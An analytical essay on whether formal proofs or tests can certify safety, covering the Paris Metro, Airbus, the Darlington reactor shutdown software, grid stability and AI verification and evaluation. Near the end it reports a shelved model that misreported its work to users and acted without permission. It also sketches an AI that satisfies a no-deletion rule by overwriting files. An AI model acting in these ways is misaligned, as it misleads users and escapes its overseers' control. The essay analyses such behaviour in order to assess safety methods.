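Like a critical energy for a grid, the safety property guarantees that a system that starts on the safe side can never cross over. But it is much easier to establish, because the developers check a finite list of operations, each of which changes a few variables at a definite moment. If a proof fails, they can rewrite the operation, whereas an engineer whose energy function fails cannot redesign the grid. Step 3 of the proof assumes that the sensors are right, so even a valid proof does not rule out a collision if a sensor misses a train.

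For line 14, the developers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B models, which they translated into 86,000 lines of Ada code. After completing the proofs, they found no bugs in functional tests, integration tests or tests on the line itself. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, written more than a decade after the line opened, quotes a statement that it had not had "a single malfunction". CLEARSY, which sells the main software tool for the B method, still describes the line's control software as reliable in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024).

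These reports come from people with a stake in the method, and nobody built the same software without proof for comparison. But tests usually find errors in new software of this size, so finding none is hard to attribute to luck.

Later projects give a better idea of the work involved. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, describes one that produced 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 proof obligations. Software proved all but 3.3 percent of them automatically. People had to guide the remaining proofs, about 1,440, which took 4.6 person-months. For the Canarsie line in New York, developers spent 28 person-months writing the requirements in mathematical form, and nine each on refinement, guided proofs and functional tests. The specification took about half of this effort and the guided proofs about a sixth.

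Interlockings, which prevent signallers from sending two trains along conflicting routes, are a second natural use for proof on railways. Bonvoisin includes them in RATP's programme to modernize its equipment with computers. Suppose a station has 100 signals, switches and track sections, each with two possible states. They can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, far too many to test. A model checker is a program that examines every state a system can reach, and it can sometimes do this without listing the states one by one. As ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Methods in Industry*, a model checker either confirms that the design always meets its specification or produces a counterexample. An engineer can act on a counterexample because it shows a case where the design fails, whereas a grid that fails an energy test may still be safe.

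EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, highly recommends formal methods at its two most demanding safety levels, but developers can comply without them. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* describes software at the most demanding level, developed with the B method for an airport shuttle near Paris.

### Proof in place of tests on aircraft

Aircraft makers must certify their software under the standard DO-178. It distinguishes high-level requirements, which describe what a whole program must do, from low-level ones, which describe what each function must do. Traditionally, engineers check the low-level requirements with unit tests, which run a function on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones.

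The current version, DO-178C, dates from late 2011, and its supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some of these tests with proof. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus does this. An engineer first writes a contract for each function, consisting of a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. For a function that limits a rudder command, the contract might require the output to lie between −30 and 30 degrees and to equal the command when the command is already in that range. A unit test could try commands of 0, 29, 31 and −50 degrees, whereas a proof tool checks the code against the contract for every possible command.

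Developers who rely on tests must also measure how much of the code their tests exercised. That measurement doesn't apply to a proof, so DO-333 replaces it with four other checks.

| Check | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has a proof, and every assumption in the proof has a justification |
| Complete | The requirements specify an output for every input condition |
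| Dataflow | No output depends on an input that it should not depend on |
| Extraneous | The program contains no code that nobody asked for |

Human reviewers must still do the last check, because the standard does not accept formal analysis as a way to find all such code. No formal method can detect every missing requirement.

Airbus has replaced some unit tests with proof on the A380, A350 and A400M. It began before the standard provided for this. According to the trade publication Military Embedded Systems, Airbus used a proof tool called Caveat this way on the A380 in 2002. The older standard mentioned formal methods only as an "alternative method", and *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (HCSS slides, 2011) notes that persuading the certification authorities was not trivial.

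Airbus still needs many tests. It writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it uses integration tests to check that the functions work together. These tests also cover timing and hardware behaviour. Engineers prove properties of the source code, but the aircraft runs machine instructions that a compiler produces from it, so they must also show that the compiler preserves those properties. In early 2026, AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) announced the first approval that lets an aircraft developer claim certification credit for this from the compiler itself, on a computer for ATR's regional aircraft.

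Airbus had an economic motive for using proof. By 2018 verification accounted for about 70 percent of the cost of its avionics software (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, *Formalise to automate*), and the company wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 percent. Proof helps most when software changes, because engineers can rerun the tool instead of rewriting tests by hand. Aircraft software grew so large that testing it by hand became too expensive, whereas simulating the grid got cheaper.

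Safety was a weaker reason to change. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements, although the industry uses very little formal verification. The failures came from the requirements. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic system pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, a hazard the designers had not dealt with. Proving that the software met its requirements would not have prevented either crash.

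### Flight-control clearance

An aircraft maker must also show that the aircraft handles safely at every permitted combination of speed, altitude, weight and balance. Engineers call this work flight-control clearance when it covers the rules by which software turns a pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. They still judge the aircraft's motion largely by simulation and flight test. As on a grid, there are far too many combinations of conditions to try them all, especially once engineers add gusts or equipment failures.

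Dassault has applied both proof and testing to the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. Since 2004 a group there has experimented with proving that the software copes with abnormal inputs. According to Moy and Ledinot, the group had to prove a few hundred properties, mostly that values stay within range, for units averaging about 50,000 lines of code. One tool proved about 85 percent of them by tracking the range of values each variable could take, and automated theorem provers handled the rest. Engineers run functional tests of the control rules themselves with a pilot at the controls and the real hardware connected.

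Within one certification process, Dassault uses proof to check that the software's numbers stay in range and a pilot to check that the aircraft flies properly. The modelling burden explains this split better than institutional inertia or auditability, since the engineers and regulators are the same in both cases. The software's behaviour follows from its code, but the aircraft's motion depends on airflow that engineers can only measure and approximate. A pilot also judges whether the aircraft feels controllable, which is hard to write as a specification.

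### The shutdown software at Darlington

Ontario Hydro, which had tried an energy function on its grid in 1986, was also building a nuclear power station at Darlington, east of Toronto. The station was the first in Canada to rely on software to decide when to shut down a reactor. Each reactor has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid.

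The utility tested the software extensively, but by 1987 the Canadian nuclear regulator doubted that anyone could tell from the documents whether the software was correct. The regulator hired David Parnas, a computer scientist, who recommended a redesign. The utility refused because it considered the existing code sound and thought new code would introduce new risks. In 1989, with the station nearly ready to start, the two sides agreed on a mathematical check of the existing code.

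One team of analysts wrote the requirements as tables. A second wrote tables of what each part of the code did, and a third compared the two sets. Wassyng and Lawford, in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, reproduce a table from 1989 that concerns low sensor readings. In simplified form, it amounts to this:

| Sensor reading | Low-reading signal |
|---|---|
| Below 2,745 | On |
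| 2,745 to 2,795 | No change |
| Above 2,795 | Off |

The rows cover every possible reading and never overlap. If a programmer had made the code switch the signal off throughout the middle range, a tester who started with the signal off and entered a reading of 2,770 would see the correct result, but an analyst who compared the tables would find "Off" where the requirement was "No change".

The analysts worked by hand, with little more than a spreadsheet, so their proofs were less rigorous than proofs checked by computer. The regulator still accepted them and licensed the first reactor for full power in February 1990. The specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 thick binders.

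### What the check cost and found

Estimates of the cost of verification vary widely. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) puts the total cost of the shutdown computers at about 16 million Canadian dollars, a quarter of which, or $4 million, went on verification. Kelly, who worked on the project, puts the cost of the proofs at more than $18 million in *Parnas Tables*. He seems to have assumed 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. The survey gives a figure of 35 person-years, which would cost about $11 million at the same hours and rate.

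The delay probably cost more than the work. Craigen and colleagues estimate that problems with the shutdown software delayed the licence by at least two or three months, at $20 million a month in interest. However, Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings had delayed the station too.

People involved also disagree about the benefit. Kelly says the utility spent more than $30 million "with no increase in safety". Parnas says the review found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Craigen and colleagues conclude that the analysts found discrepancies and that the utility changed the code in the few cases where safety was at issue. Their account supports Parnas's claim that the review found errors, but it doesn't show that those errors would ever have caused harm.

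The regulator considered the software safe but too hard to maintain, and ordered a redesign. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) reports that the licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems until the software was redesigned. This time the developers wrote a standard first and organized the software so that they could verify it in smaller steps. They also used a theorem prover for some of the proofs. The new methods still handled logic much better than timing.

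Darlington is strong evidence that regulators can audit proofs. The regulator asked for mathematics because it could not review the software any other way. Its reviewer needed one or two months to learn the notation, then wrote many proofs himself to check the utility's. After the developers finished the redesigned software, the regulator chose one part of the work and reviewed it in detail. Because the developers could not predict which part it would choose, they had to do all of the work properly. NERC's auditors sample protection systems for much the same reason.

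Nuclear engineers found the original tabular notation almost unreadable. They accepted it after the developers removed most of the special symbols and turned the tables sideways, so that people could read them from left to right.

### Which conditions mattered

The proofs in each of these cases covered discrete logic, in which a signal is on or off and a program changes its variables in separate steps. Proof worked less well on timing at Darlington, and Airbus and Dassault still use tests to check how software interacts with hardware or moving air. A grid's stability depends almost entirely on timing and physical behavior, where proof is more difficult.

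It also helps if developers design the software to be proved, but the regulator accepted proofs of the original Darlington code even though its programmers had never heard of formal methods and there was no agreed standard for judging the result. Designing for proof therefore seems to affect the cost more than whether a regulator accepts the proof.

A standard that gives credit for proof was not necessary either, since regulators accepted proofs at both Airbus and Darlington before such standards existed. This is further evidence that NERC's requirement to simulate does not explain why the industry relies on simulation. A utility that had shown certificates worked on real equipment could have argued for a change in the rule, as Airbus did.

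The specifications were long, and the models for line 14, including all the refinements, had more lines than the code. But developers could divide the work into small pieces, such as one contract for each function or one table for each part of a program, and check each piece almost separately. Proving grid stability is harder to divide because stability is a property of the whole grid.

Someone with power over the project also had to want the proof or be willing to accept it. RATP promoted the B method and bought the resulting software. The Canadian regulator could keep a finished power station idle. Ontario Hydro reluctantly agreed to the proofs because the alternative was to keep paying interest on a station that earned nothing. Craigen and colleagues believe it would have abandoned the software if returning to hardware had been practical.

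Nobody put similar pressure on the same utility to certify its grid. Habit may therefore explain more of the grid's reliance on simulation than the trials of energy functions suggest. But even if a regulator had demanded a stability certificate in 1986, no engineer could have supplied one for a real grid, with its losses, relays and voltage regulators, whereas the analysts at Darlington had the complete program to examine.

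Even when all these conditions hold, developers may use proof for only part of the work. Most aircraft software consists of discrete logic, its standard gives credit for proof, and its makers want to spend less on tests. Yet Brahmi and colleagues, who were expanding the use of proof at Airbus, considered completely formal development impractical for most avionics software. They planned to choose between proof and testing for each function.

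## Formal certificates for AI: what would have to be modelled and proved

The engineers at Airbus and Darlington proved properties of code that people had written to follow stated rules. Developers choose a neural network's structure but don't write its rules. They run a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network gives good answers on examples. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but reading them doesn't explain why the network gives one answer and not another.

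Some researchers want AI systems to have formal certificates anyway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that tests alone cannot show that it meets them. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the 17 people who wrote the paper. Dalrymple was at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funding body whose Safeguarded AI programme pursued the same idea.

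### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts, each with a counterpart in grid stability. The table uses one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car.

| Part | What it does | On a grid | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings | The swing equations and the data for the network after the fault | Roads, weather, sensors, other vehicles and people |
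| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The generators stay in step | A ranked set of driving rules |
| Verifier | Produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model | An energy test with a valid Lyapunov function | A proof, or an upper bound on the chance of breaking a rule |

The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, be conservative. A grid model has to cover much less, because it can ignore everything that doesn't affect the generators within about ten seconds.

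The verifier does not have to understand the neural network. Suppose a grid operator let an AI system decide how much each generator should produce. The operator could try to prove that the system will never choose an unsafe schedule, whatever the demand, or it could run an energy test on each proposed schedule and reject any that fails. Dalrymple and colleagues accept either method, because the guarantee concerns only what the system does. Checking each schedule is far easier, but the operator then needs a safe fallback when one is rejected, and it can't simply reuse yesterday's schedule if demand has risen since.

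The paper ranks verifiers from Level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Grid methods fit this scale fairly well. NERC's table of required events resembles Level 2, a standard set of tests that lets auditors compare systems. Planners who drew random operating conditions for each listed fault would reach about Level 3. A valid Lyapunov function belongs at Level 9, and the one-page equal-area proof for a single generator belongs at Level 10.

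Dalrymple and colleagues require at least Level 8 for a strong guarantee. The studies North American planners rely on would fall well short of that, so Dalrymple and colleagues would hold AI to a stricter standard than regulators apply to the grid. One reason for the stricter standard is that short circuits aren't deliberately aimed at a grid's weak points, whereas people may search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave and may be better at finding them than the testers were.

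How much a verifier could prove depends on whether a developer wants a guarantee about a network's outputs, the ordinary software around the network, or what happens in the world as a result.

### Pushing bounds through a network

To prove a property of a network's outputs, a developer specifies a range of inputs and shows that none of them produces a forbidden output. The usual technique calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each part of the network can take.

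In a common design, each unit of the network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Suppose an input x can be anything from −1 to 1, and two units compute

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x)

The layer's output, y = a + b, never exceeds 1, because a and b each lie between 0 and 1 and are never both positive. But a verifier that records only the ranges of a and b calculates a range of 0 to 2 for y. If the specification requires y to stay below 1.5, the network is safe but the verifier can't prove it. This false alarm, like those from the closest unstable equilibrium point method, comes from discarding information.

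The error grows with depth. Suppose the next layer is an identical pair of units whose input is 2y − 1. The true input again lies between −1 and 1, but the calculated range is −1 to 3, which gives an upper bound of 4 on the next output. The bound doubles at every layer, so after ten layers it is 1,024, while the true maximum is still 1.

Verifiers can tighten the bounds by enclosing each unit's output between straight lines, as Vu and Turitsyn did with the sine terms in a grid's equations. For x between −1 and 1, a never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and b never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These two lines sum to 1 for every x, so the bound is now exact. In larger networks the bounds are looser, because the small gaps between the lines and the units' real behaviour add up across layers.

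Another remedy is to split the problem into cases. If the verifier treats positive and negative x separately, one unit is always zero in each half and simple ranges give the right answer. However, every unit that needs a split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

Networks of that size provided an early serious application in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 networks to replace the system's very large table of advice. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five inputs (the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and both aircraft's speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict". In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues built a solver called Reluplex that splits a unit only when necessary. They used it to prove,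 for example, that over a specified range of distances and speeds, a network's advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

The proof covers only the advice. Whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on how fast they turn and whether the sensor readings are correct, so proving that they will requires a model of flight. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that without a world model a verifier can relate inputs only to outputs, not to outcomes.

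Size is a more immediate obstacle for the AI systems that most people use. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so a model with three billion is about 230,000 times as large.

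Hatfield-Dodds also warns against treating a computer's numbers as exact. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic is therefore about a slightly different program. He concludes that such a proof is irrelevant to the real program, which seems too strong when the result has a wide margin. A verifier can also include rounding errors in the ranges it computes, though this makes the ranges looser.

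Even an unlimited verifier would be useful only if there were a property worth proving. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example that the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words lie between 0 and 1. This property is easy to specify, but proving it would not address concerns about what the model will write.

### Proving the software around the network

An AI product also contains a lot of ordinary software, which checks passwords, limits the files a model can open and shuts the model down. Railways learned to prove this kind of discrete logic correct, and AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce.

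Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest example. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. A tool turned each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a crash, and Claude had to prove it. An input of only 100 bytes has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values, so no amount of fuzzing could rule out a crash.

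The proofs are very long. OpenNET's Russian account of the work, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives a total of about 180 million lines for Rocq, a program that checks proofs. That is about 33 lines per machine instruction, or 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. By comparison, the B models for line 14 of the Paris Metro were only slightly longer than the code.

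Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat, a library that parses XML. This is evidence that proofs can be worth the trouble. At Darlington, by contrast, participants were still arguing years later about whether the proofs had uncovered anything that mattered.

However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees apply only to particular ways of calling each library, on a modelled Linux system with a RISC-V processor. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors. A library that never crashes may also still return wrong answers. Claude proved something stronger about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression program, by showing that the code conforms to the published standard, which already specified what the program should do.

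Others are extending this work to x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a computer-checked proof that covers everything a Linux program does from start to finish. Two companies produced it using leading AI models and expert guidance. Because the proof is about machine instructions, nobody has to trust the compiler that generated them, which was a separate worry for Airbus.

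Verified software could restrict an AI system even if the network inside it is not verified. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working after a set time or can be switched off remotely. They add that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out. They therefore want to extend verification down to the sensors and chips.

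Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Ordinary software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using neural networks for those tasks. Building AI that only gives advice does not help much either, because a programmer can put it in a loop that prompts it for the next action and carries that action out.

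He identifies a limit of verified barriers. Suppose a company lets an AI system send email and proves that the system can write only to approved addresses. The proof rules out a leak by email to an unapproved address. It doesn't establish that messages to approved addresses are honest, and the company can't block those messages because sending them is the system's job.

### Does the difficulty just move?

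To rule out a dishonest or dangerous message, the company would need a guarantee about effects on the world. Hatfield-Dodds's main objection here is that the proposal only moves the problem into the world model, because the developer then has to convince people that this model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer developers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what might go wrong and arguing directly about why it would or wouldn't.

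He illustrates the difficulty with DNA synthesizers, machines that assemble genetic material to order. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro, who also worked on the guaranteed safe AI paper, proposed requiring a proof that whatever such a machine makes is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

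A narrower requirement avoids most of this. Dalrymple and colleagues include among their near-term examples a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a list, the machine has to compare each order with the list, and the proof is mostly about software. But a new pathogen that isn't on the list would pass. The designer uses a finite list of dangers because a full model of biology is impossible, much as grid planners used N-1 to limit the failures they had to check.

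Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they offer three replies.

A world model can include uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account. For people, whose behaviour nobody can predict precisely, the model can allow a whole set of possible actions and require safety under all of them. This is sound, but it makes the guarantee conservative again. Suppose a car must be able to avoid a pedestrian who might step into the road five metres ahead at any moment. Even with good brakes and no reaction time, it could not exceed about 32 kilometres per hour. On a street with people on both pavements, it would have to crawl. A designer can narrow the set by assuming that pedestrians usually look first, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption.

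The weakest of the three replies is that a sufficiently accurate model must be possible, because the worst scenarios involve AI systems that predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. But a proof of safety has to cover every plan, not just the one that an attacker needs to work. The AI system's knowledge may also be spread across billions of weights in a form that no auditor can inspect.

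Their best reply is the last one, that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. A tester who declares a system safe after 1,000 trials also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and may never say so. The history of the grid partly supports this reply. Western utilities could find their modelling errors because the models were explicit enough to compare with measurements, but they did not act on those errors until after the 1996 blackout.

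Proponents can also make the proof easier by choosing what to build. A designer can write a specification for the whole system even when nobody can write one for its parts. No formula defines what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anyone" refers only to positions and speeds. Dalrymple and colleagues would also use more rigorous models for sensors than for social behaviour. Choosing what to build resembles the proposal to give new inverters a current limiter that suits the proof, and it has the same weakness, because engineers can redesign their own equipment but not the people and older machines around it.

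### AI learns to find proofs

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their paper, even simple proofs about software needed highly specialized labour. They expected AI to take over much of it, and this part of their forecast has held up well.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, in the Lean language. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had been working towards the same goal in a community project since 2024.

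That proof formalized existing mathematics. The next month, AI produced a major result of its own about 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Since 1999 many researchers had worked on the assumption, called the exponential time hypothesis, that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n, as 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of n.

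Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains how OpenAI refuted it. The company published an algorithm whose running time is roughly

2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n)

This exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n, however small. OpenAI also released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. An internal Claude model discovered another refutation, which Anthropic posted in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

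Verification tools often turn a question about a circuit or program into a problem of this type, but the faster algorithm will not help them. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers use today.

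AI found the proof, which is what matters for verification. In 2022 Fortnow thought it a distant dream that AI might fill in the details of one of his proofs and check it. He now writes that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years.

AI still fails at most of the hard problems people give it. In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, but according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), these were under 10 percent of the problems it had tried. A mathematician can set aside the problems AI fails to solve, but a grid operator needs a proof for its own grid. The success rate should be higher in engineering, where most proofs should be easier than those of famous open problems, but an operator would want to know how much higher.

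### Which of the grid's obstacles would remain

Cheap proof search would remove much of the modelling burden. Northern States Power needed a research project to fit the energy method to its direct-current links and voltage equipment. If an AI system could repeat that work whenever a control changed, operators would no longer wait years for a new energy function when they added a component. The proof would have to cover a wide range of conditions in advance, because a control room that reassesses its grid every few minutes cannot wait 11 days for a new one.

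Formal proof might even help with inverters, whose software planners often receive only in compiled form. Anthropic and Leip have shown that AI can help prove properties of compiled code directly. Planners could therefore ask a manufacturer for a proof that its software never disconnects the plant while the measured voltage stays within agreed limits. Such a guarantee would have been useful to planners near Odessa, though they would still have had to trust the measurements and the rest of the plant's equipment.

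Auditing would become easier too. In the dispute over BCU, engineers argued about whether real grids met a condition that the theory needed. A proof in Lean or Rocq has to establish such a condition or list it as an assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, so nobody has to read the millions of lines it may contain. A person still has to read the theorem statement and decide whether it means what was intended. Szeider did this for OpenAI's result and confirmed that the Lean statement was the intended one, apart from the weaker bound. The statement that a grid is stable would be much longer, because it would have to define every device.

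Chiang's 1989 theorem rules out a general energy function for a grid of several machines with losses, so even a more capable AI prover could not find one. AI might find functions that work only near the normal operating point, and might make them less conservative. But a better function won't remove any conservatism that comes from not knowing how many motors are running.

Much of the work also lies outside the proofs. Specification took about half of the effort on New York's Canarsie line, and two-thirds of the work would have remained even if AI had done all the refinement and guided proofs. AI can also help write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to suggest new ones and find cases where two candidate specifications conflict, but people would still have to choose between them.

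Choosing a specification is harder for AI than for a grid. Engineers agree on what it means for a generator to lose synchronism, but people disagree about whether a piece of advice is harmful. A developer can substitute a rule that is easier to check, such as a ban on deleting a user's files. An AI system trying to free up space could then overwrite the files with empty ones, which does the same damage without breaking the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such substitutes tend to fail once a system optimizes against them. A rough specification does less harm on a grid because generators don't optimize against it.

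Errors in the world model would also remain, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for their effect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If an AI system has an error rate of one in a million per step, its guarantee is 99.9 percent over 1,000 steps but only 37 percent over a million. The developer also has to justify the one-in-a-million figure with evidence from outside the model, because no proof inside it can do so. If that evidence came from random trials alone, the developer would need about three million trials without an error, all drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system.

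## Empirical evaluation of AI: what tests decide today

Nobody has a proof that a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) is safe to release. Developers instead base the decision on evaluations, in which they run the model on chosen tasks or scenarios and record what it does. Governments that want their own assessment also run evaluations.

Many large developers publish a framework that sets out how test results will affect their decisions. It defines capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might become able to do, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. If tests indicate that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared major developers and found no public framework at some and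 no mention of audits in the frameworks of others.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it runs these tests under permissive conditions, with some safety filters switched off, to find out what a model can do. AISI has no regulations to enforce, so a bad result does not by itself stop a release.

Capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, because a model that fails a task might succeed with more time or better tools. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks with a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, it found that performance was still improving at that limit. A grid simulation that stops after ten seconds can similarly miss swings that would have grown dangerous later. Underestimating a model's capabilities is unsafe whenever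 a developer cites its failure on a test as evidence that it is harmless.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act places special obligations on developers of the most advanced models. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, gain access to models and recall them.

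Developers can meet these obligations by following a voluntary code of practice or by showing compliance another way. The code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, applies to very few companies (its drafters assumed between 5 and 15). Each must assess four risks, which the talk *The EU Code of Practice* lists as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

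The table compares the code with the NERC standard for grid planners.

| | Grid planners in North America | Developers who follow the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to study | NERC prescribes categories of event | The developer writes its own scenarios for each risk |
| Method | Simulation with the planner's grid models | "State-of-the-art" evaluations, including open-ended testing |
| Pass mark | NERC sets the main criteria, such as no loss of synchronism after a single failure | The developer defines and justifies its own |
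| After a failure | The planner writes a corrective action plan | The developer adds safeguards and reassesses the risk, or withholds the model |
| Evidence | Study files for auditors | A report to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |

The code requires developers to evaluate their models. Its examples of suitable methods include question sets, benchmarks, simulations and attempts by testers to make the model misbehave, but not proof. Something like proof appears only in a separate list of possible safeguards, which includes techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". A developer could therefore use a proof to reduce a risk, but would still have to run evaluations to measure the remaining risk.

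This resembles the position of certificates under NERC's rules, and it is equally poor evidence of the drafters' motives. They may have preferred tests, or they may have seen no point in asking for a proof that nobody could supply.

Some of the code's other provisions address weaknesses that grid operators discovered through failures. A developer must leave a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar past assessments were. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold, and update its report if a serious incident undermines that case. If its model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer normally has two days to notify the authorities and must later explain the root cause. Before the 1996 blackout, Western utilities had no comparable duty to correct their models.

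### The model that OpenAI shelved

Test results sometimes stop a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

OpenAI's new model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to continue without asking permission (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

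A failed test of this kind is more informative than a passed one, so tests are much better suited to blocking a release than to justifying one. If a model deceives users in a test, the developer knows that it can do so, but a model that behaves well in 1,000 tests may still deceive someone in the next conversation. A stability certificate, by contrast, can confirm that a system is safe but not that it is unsafe.

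OpenAI also chose the tests, set the standard for passing, judged the result and made the decision itself, and the EU code would have left it much the same freedom. The episode is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable product because of its own tests, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a developer is inclined to overlook a bad result.

### A real system in artificial surroundings

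A contingency study simulates both the grid and everything that happens to it. An AI evaluation runs the real AI model, and only its surroundings, such as the files, websites and people it deals with, are artificial. Because evaluators don't need equations to represent the AI model, they avoid errors in modelling the system itself, like those that misled planners in 1996.

AI evaluators also lack equations that would let them generalize from one test result to another. A grid planner knows from the swing equation that if a generator survives one fault, it will also survive a shorter one, but an evaluator has no equation for inferring that a model will refuse a milder request because it refused a dangerous one.

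There is also no agreed list of faults for AI. In other industries, engineers often build such a list from what Bloomfield and Rushby call design basis events, such as the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that might strike a reactor building. A plant that withstands the worst tsunami should withstand smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be hard to list enough events for AI, because the events vary in so many ways. It is also unclear what would make one event worse than another. Engineers can rank tsunamis by height, but nobody knows how to rank everything people might type into a chatbot.

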